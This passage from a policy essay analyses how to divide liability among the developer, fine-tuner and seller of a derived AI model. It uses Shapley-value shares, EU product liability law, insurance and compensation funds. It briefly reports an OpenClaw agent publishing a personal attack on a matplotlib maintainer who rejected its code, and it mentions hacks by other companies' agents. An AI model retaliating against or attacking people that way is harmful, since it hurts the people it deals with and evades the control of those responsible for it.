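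Partnership on AI also suggests that hosts could review a model's documentation before publishing it. A reviewer would have noticed that B's page mentioned no safety tests. But Partnership on AI warns that such reviews fit badly with models that developers keep revising, and could turn a neutral host into a publisher.

A more basic objection is that people face no consequences for ignoring the list, so it creates no accountability in Bovens's sense. It could still help a court or an insurer work out what careful people in each role normally do.

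### Contribution, knowledge, control and the capacity to prevent harm

The four criteria in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* base responsibility on what each person did and could have done. The business that uses the AI stays mainly responsible, but its suppliers share responsibility. This is fairer than assigning each role a fixed duty, because it can distinguish a hobbyist from a large company that did the same fine-tuning.

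The paper draws on British finance for one way to involve suppliers. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates banks and investment firms, requires firms that outsource important work to make sure their suppliers report problems, cooperate with the regulator and give access to data and premises. The rule binds only the financial firms, but technology suppliers have responded by offering contracts that meet it.

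Under a similar rule, C would have had to obtain certain information and promises from whoever supplied its models. B could hardly have signed a contract under a pseudonym, so C would have had to choose another model. Volunteers would have no new legal duties, but those who documented their work badly would lose commercial users. The likely drawback is that companies would turn to models from large suppliers with legal departments, even where a volunteer model was just as safe. According to the paper, suppliers are also likely to resist making promises about systems whose behaviour they cannot predict.

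Two reasonable judges could still apply the four criteria to A, B and C and arrive at very different shares, because the criteria do not produce a number.

### Working out shares of the loss

Game theory has a method for dividing responsibility numerically. The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, and it works equally well for losses.

Suppose the customer's medical costs, lost earnings and other losses come to €900,000. Suppose also that a court finds all three careless: A because its warnings held up only for some wordings and it gave modifiers no tests to repeat, and B and C because they never checked for missing warnings. An expert then estimates how much harm each combination of failures would have caused:

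- A and C together: €300,000
- B and C together: €300,000
- all three: €900,000
- any other combination: nothing

Since there was only one accident, €300,000 here means a one-in-three chance of the same injury. C is part of every harmful combination because a proper test by C would have caught the fault.

Shapley's method adds the failures one at a time, measures how much each one increases the harm, and averages those increases over every possible order. In the order A, C, B, for example, A's failure does no harm by itself, C's raises the total to €300,000, and B's adds the remaining €600,000. The averaged shares add up to the loss. The more obvious measure, how much harm each could have prevented by being careful, gives €600,000 for A, €600,000 for B and €900,000 for C, which add up to €2.1 million, more than twice the loss.

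| Order | Added by A | Added by B | Added by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | €900,000 |
| A, C, B | 0 | €600,000 | €300,000 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | €900,000 |
| B, C, A | €600,000 | 0 | €300,000 |
| C, A, B | €300,000 | €600,000 | 0 |
| C, B, A | €600,000 | €300,000 | 0 |
| Average | €250,000 | €250,000 | €400,000 |

The averages always add up to the loss. Two people whose failures have the same effect pay the same, and someone whose failure makes no difference in any combination pays nothing. If either of two failures would have been enough alone to cause the loss, each person pays half, and neither escapes liability.

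The result depends on the expert's estimates, which are shaky. Nobody can observe what would have happened if A had been more careful. Testing the surviving model files could improve some of the estimates, and might change the shares a good deal. In the invented test results used earlier to measure each step, C's product failed to warn 70 times in 100, but only 4 times without B's fine-tuning. On those figures, the harm from A and C together would be about €51,000 instead of €300,000. With the other estimates unchanged, A's share would fall to about €209,000 and C's to €359,000, while B's would rise to €333,000.

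The parties would also argue about what to count. The calculation above counts failures. If it counted participation instead, the figure for B and C together would be zero, because they could have done no harm without A's model. A's share would rise to €350,000, even though A had done nothing differently. Counting failures is surely fairer, but the court would first have to decide what counts as a failure.

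The method also leaves out that C charged for its product and A did not, and that B could have avoided the problem with an hour's work. It is probably most useful in a settlement, where it would show both sides which estimate they actually disagree on.

### If B cannot be found

Under several liability, each person owes only their own share. If B remains a pseudonym, the customer collects €650,000 from A and C and is €250,000 short. Under joint and several liability, she can demand the full amount from anyone who is liable, and that person can then try to recover the others' shares. She no longer has to find B, but A and C have to decide which of them pays for B. If they divide B's share in proportion to their own:

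A pays 250,000 + 250,000 × 250,000/650,000 ≈ €346,000

C pays 400,000 + 250,000 × 400,000/650,000 ≈ €554,000

| Rule | A pays | C pays | Customer goes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | €250,000 | €400,000 | €250,000 |
| Joint liability, with B's share spread in proportion | €346,000 | €554,000 | 0 |
| Joint liability, with C taking B's share | €250,000 | €650,000 | 0 |
| Only the seller is liable | 0 | €900,000 | 0 |

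The table assumes that both can pay, which is doubtful for A. If A had 50 members and they split the €346,000 equally, each would owe nearly €7,000 for a model that earned them nothing. If the members were personally and jointly liable, she could instead collect the full amount from a single member who owned a house, and few people would volunteer on those terms.

The customer can reply that she did even less to deserve the loss. That is a good reason to pay her in full, but not to make A pay part of B's share. It seems fairer for C to pay B's share, because C chose to build a product on a file from someone it could not identify, whereas A had no say in who downloaded its model.

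The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies a similar principle to shops and other distributors. If no manufacturer, importer or similar business in the EU can be identified, the customer can ask the distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that fails to do so within a month is itself liable (Council of the EU, 2024).

Whether A should pay its own €250,000 is harder to decide. A rule that held unpaid developers liable only for gross negligence or deliberate harm would spare A here, but not a group that knowingly published something dangerous. C would then pay the full €900,000, as it does under the Directive.

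The Directive makes businesses jointly and severally liable when more than one of them is responsible for the same damage. Whoever pays can claim from the others under national law. Each business also has defences that depend on its place in the chain. A component supplier can argue that the fault arose after the component left its control, and a business that modified a product can argue that the fault lies in a part it did not change. If A were a company, it could use the supplier's defence against a claim about B's fine-tuning. C could hardly use the modifier's defence, because averaging two models changes practically every weight.

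The Council of the EU's text also lets a small software company and its business customer agree that the customer will not try to recover compensation from the company. Lawmakers thus accepted that a weak supplier may need protection from a stronger buyer, and a volunteer group has an even better claim to that protection.

### Stewards, insurance and a compensation fund

If volunteers do not have to pay, someone else could at least look after their models. Lawmakers could create a steward role for models, like the one in the Cyber Resilience Act for open-source software. A steward might have to keep a working contact address, publish safety tests, pass on reports of faults and announce when it plans to stop. A non-profit such as EleutherAI could do this for its own models, and a foundation could take over the model of a collective that has broken up.

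A small organisation can manage these tasks, and they would help when a model outlives the project that made it, as BigScience's did. But nobody would have to become a steward, and the people who publish most carelessly are the least likely to look for one. B's version would probably not have had a steward. If lawmakers also made stewards liable for damages, foundations would be reluctant to adopt any models.

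Compulsory insurance for companies like C would protect the customer better. If one such company in a thousand caused an injury of this size each year, an insurer would need about €900 a year from each, plus its own costs and profit. It might also ask for C's test results before agreeing to cover the product, which is more than the AI Act requires. But insurers have few past claims to base a price on, so they may exclude harm caused by AI or charge more than a small company can afford. The European Commission must report on the availability of product liability insurance when it reviews the Directive, but not until the end of 2030.

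A compensation fund could cover the cases that insurance misses. The schemes that the Directive permits for victims of insolvent companies can also cover cases where nobody is liable under it, preferably without public money. EU countries must already have a body that compensates people injured by uninsured or unidentified drivers, commonly funded by motor insurers. B is in much the same position as a hit-and-run driver. If 9,000 companies that sold products based on open-weight models each paid €100 a year, the fund could cover one injury like the customer's annually.

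Careful companies would object to paying for careless ones, so the fund would need the right to recover its money from whoever was at fault. A fund also provides only compensation. It would pay the customer without anyone having to explain why the assistant gave no warning, and B's version might never be corrected.

### Can an arrangement make accountability impossible?

*No One to Blame* argues that some arrangements of people, institutions and AI systems make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort". The researchers reviewed 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, identified 20 conditions that undermine accountability, and wrote a diagnostic question for each. If derivation chains were such an arrangement, there would be little point in proposing how to divide responsibility along them.

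The researchers tried the questions on OpenClaw, a free program for running AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Early in 2026, an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular charting library. A maintainer rejected the change, and the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him or her. The agent had accounts under a human-sounding identity, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. The researchers found that 17 of the 20 conditions were present. OpenClaw had hundreds of contributors, no designated owner and a licence that disclaimed all liability.

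Some of the questions would get the same answer for any AI product, so a score of 17 is less damning than it sounds. Two examples are whether the system has the characteristics of a natural person and whether it can understand or learn from consequences. The answers would count against even a chatbot from an identifiable, well-insured company. Also, a search that takes more than a week shows that accountability was slow, not that it was impossible.

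The paper's detailed claims are more limited than this. Some of the conditions disappear if an organisation takes ordinary measures, such as naming a responsible person. Removing most of them would require new rules or incentives, which is hard but possible. Only a few are impossible to remove in principle, because a machine cannot be made to feel punishment or remorse. "Regardless of effort" means as long as the arrangement stays the same. That makes the claim close to true by definition, since if nobody in an arrangement is able to answer, nobody will until it changes.

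The table adapts six of the paper's questions to the case of the drain cleaner.

| Question | Answer | Could it be changed? |
|---|---|---|
| Is it clear which organisation must answer? | Yes, C must answer to the customer | – |
| Is there a responsible person within the organisation? | Not in A; perhaps in C | Yes, by naming one before release |
| Can anyone trace the harm to a decision or to data? | Partly, if the files and logs survive | For future models, yes; lost records stay lost |
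| Can the law reach those involved? | C, yes; A's members, one by one; B, only if found | Yes, if A registers and hosts verify uploaders |
| Can those responsible still intervene? | C can change its product; A and B cannot change other people's copies | Not for copies already downloaded |
| Can the model itself be punished? | No | No |

Accountability is possible here because C is a company that a court can question and order to pay. The model's inability to feel remorse doesn't matter, since nobody needs the model to answer for anything. For conditions that cannot be removed, the paper suggests making people liable regardless of fault, as the Directive does with C.

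The case would be harder without C. If the customer had downloaded B's version and run it on her own computer, there would be no seller, and she could complain only to an informal collective and a pseudonym. She might well get neither an explanation nor any money. A's members and B could still explain what they did, but the collective has no legal entity and B's account is unverified. Lawmakers and platforms could change both, though this would reduce privacy somewhat and discourage some people from publishing models. So *No One to Blame* is right that trying harder is sometimes not enough, but in this case accountability is missing because of choices that people could make differently.

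### The European argument over liability rules

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have changed some of this by helping people who sued for negligence. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The presumption might have helped the customer against A or B, but she would first have had to show that A or B had breached a duty of care. The directive would not have set anyone's share of the damages.

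The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, as part of a campaign to simplify EU law, according to Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026). The argument over liability revived after the hacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. In a European Parliament debate on AI governance on 22 October 2026, Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, nobody calls it innovative and everyone holds the manufacturer liable. She wants a law that also covers testing and development.

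Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, who leads technology policy at the Commission, has made a similar point about autonomous agents. Axel Voss, a German conservative, is among the members who see gaps in the law, so the division does not simply follow party lines.

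In *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, Soares (2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal by saying that the Commission had supported the directive but national governments were very reluctant. He also said that the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive already covered certain aspects of liability. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, objects that fines may punish a company without compensating its victims, and that people still have trouble proving fault and causation.

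Benifei is right about the AI Act. Síkela's reference to the Product Liability Directive is a better answer, but only for some victims. According to the European Parliament's summary, the directive covers damage to natural persons, so a company whose systems an agent hacks during a test would have to rely on other law. But the drain-cleaner customer already has roughly what van Sparrentak asks for.

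For volunteers, much would depend on how a new law defined a developer. The speeches Soares and Stanciuc report are about companies, but a law that covered development as well as sales could apply to A's training run unless it kept the Directive's exception for free software outside commercial activity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a narrower scheme for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. That scheme would exclude A and C.
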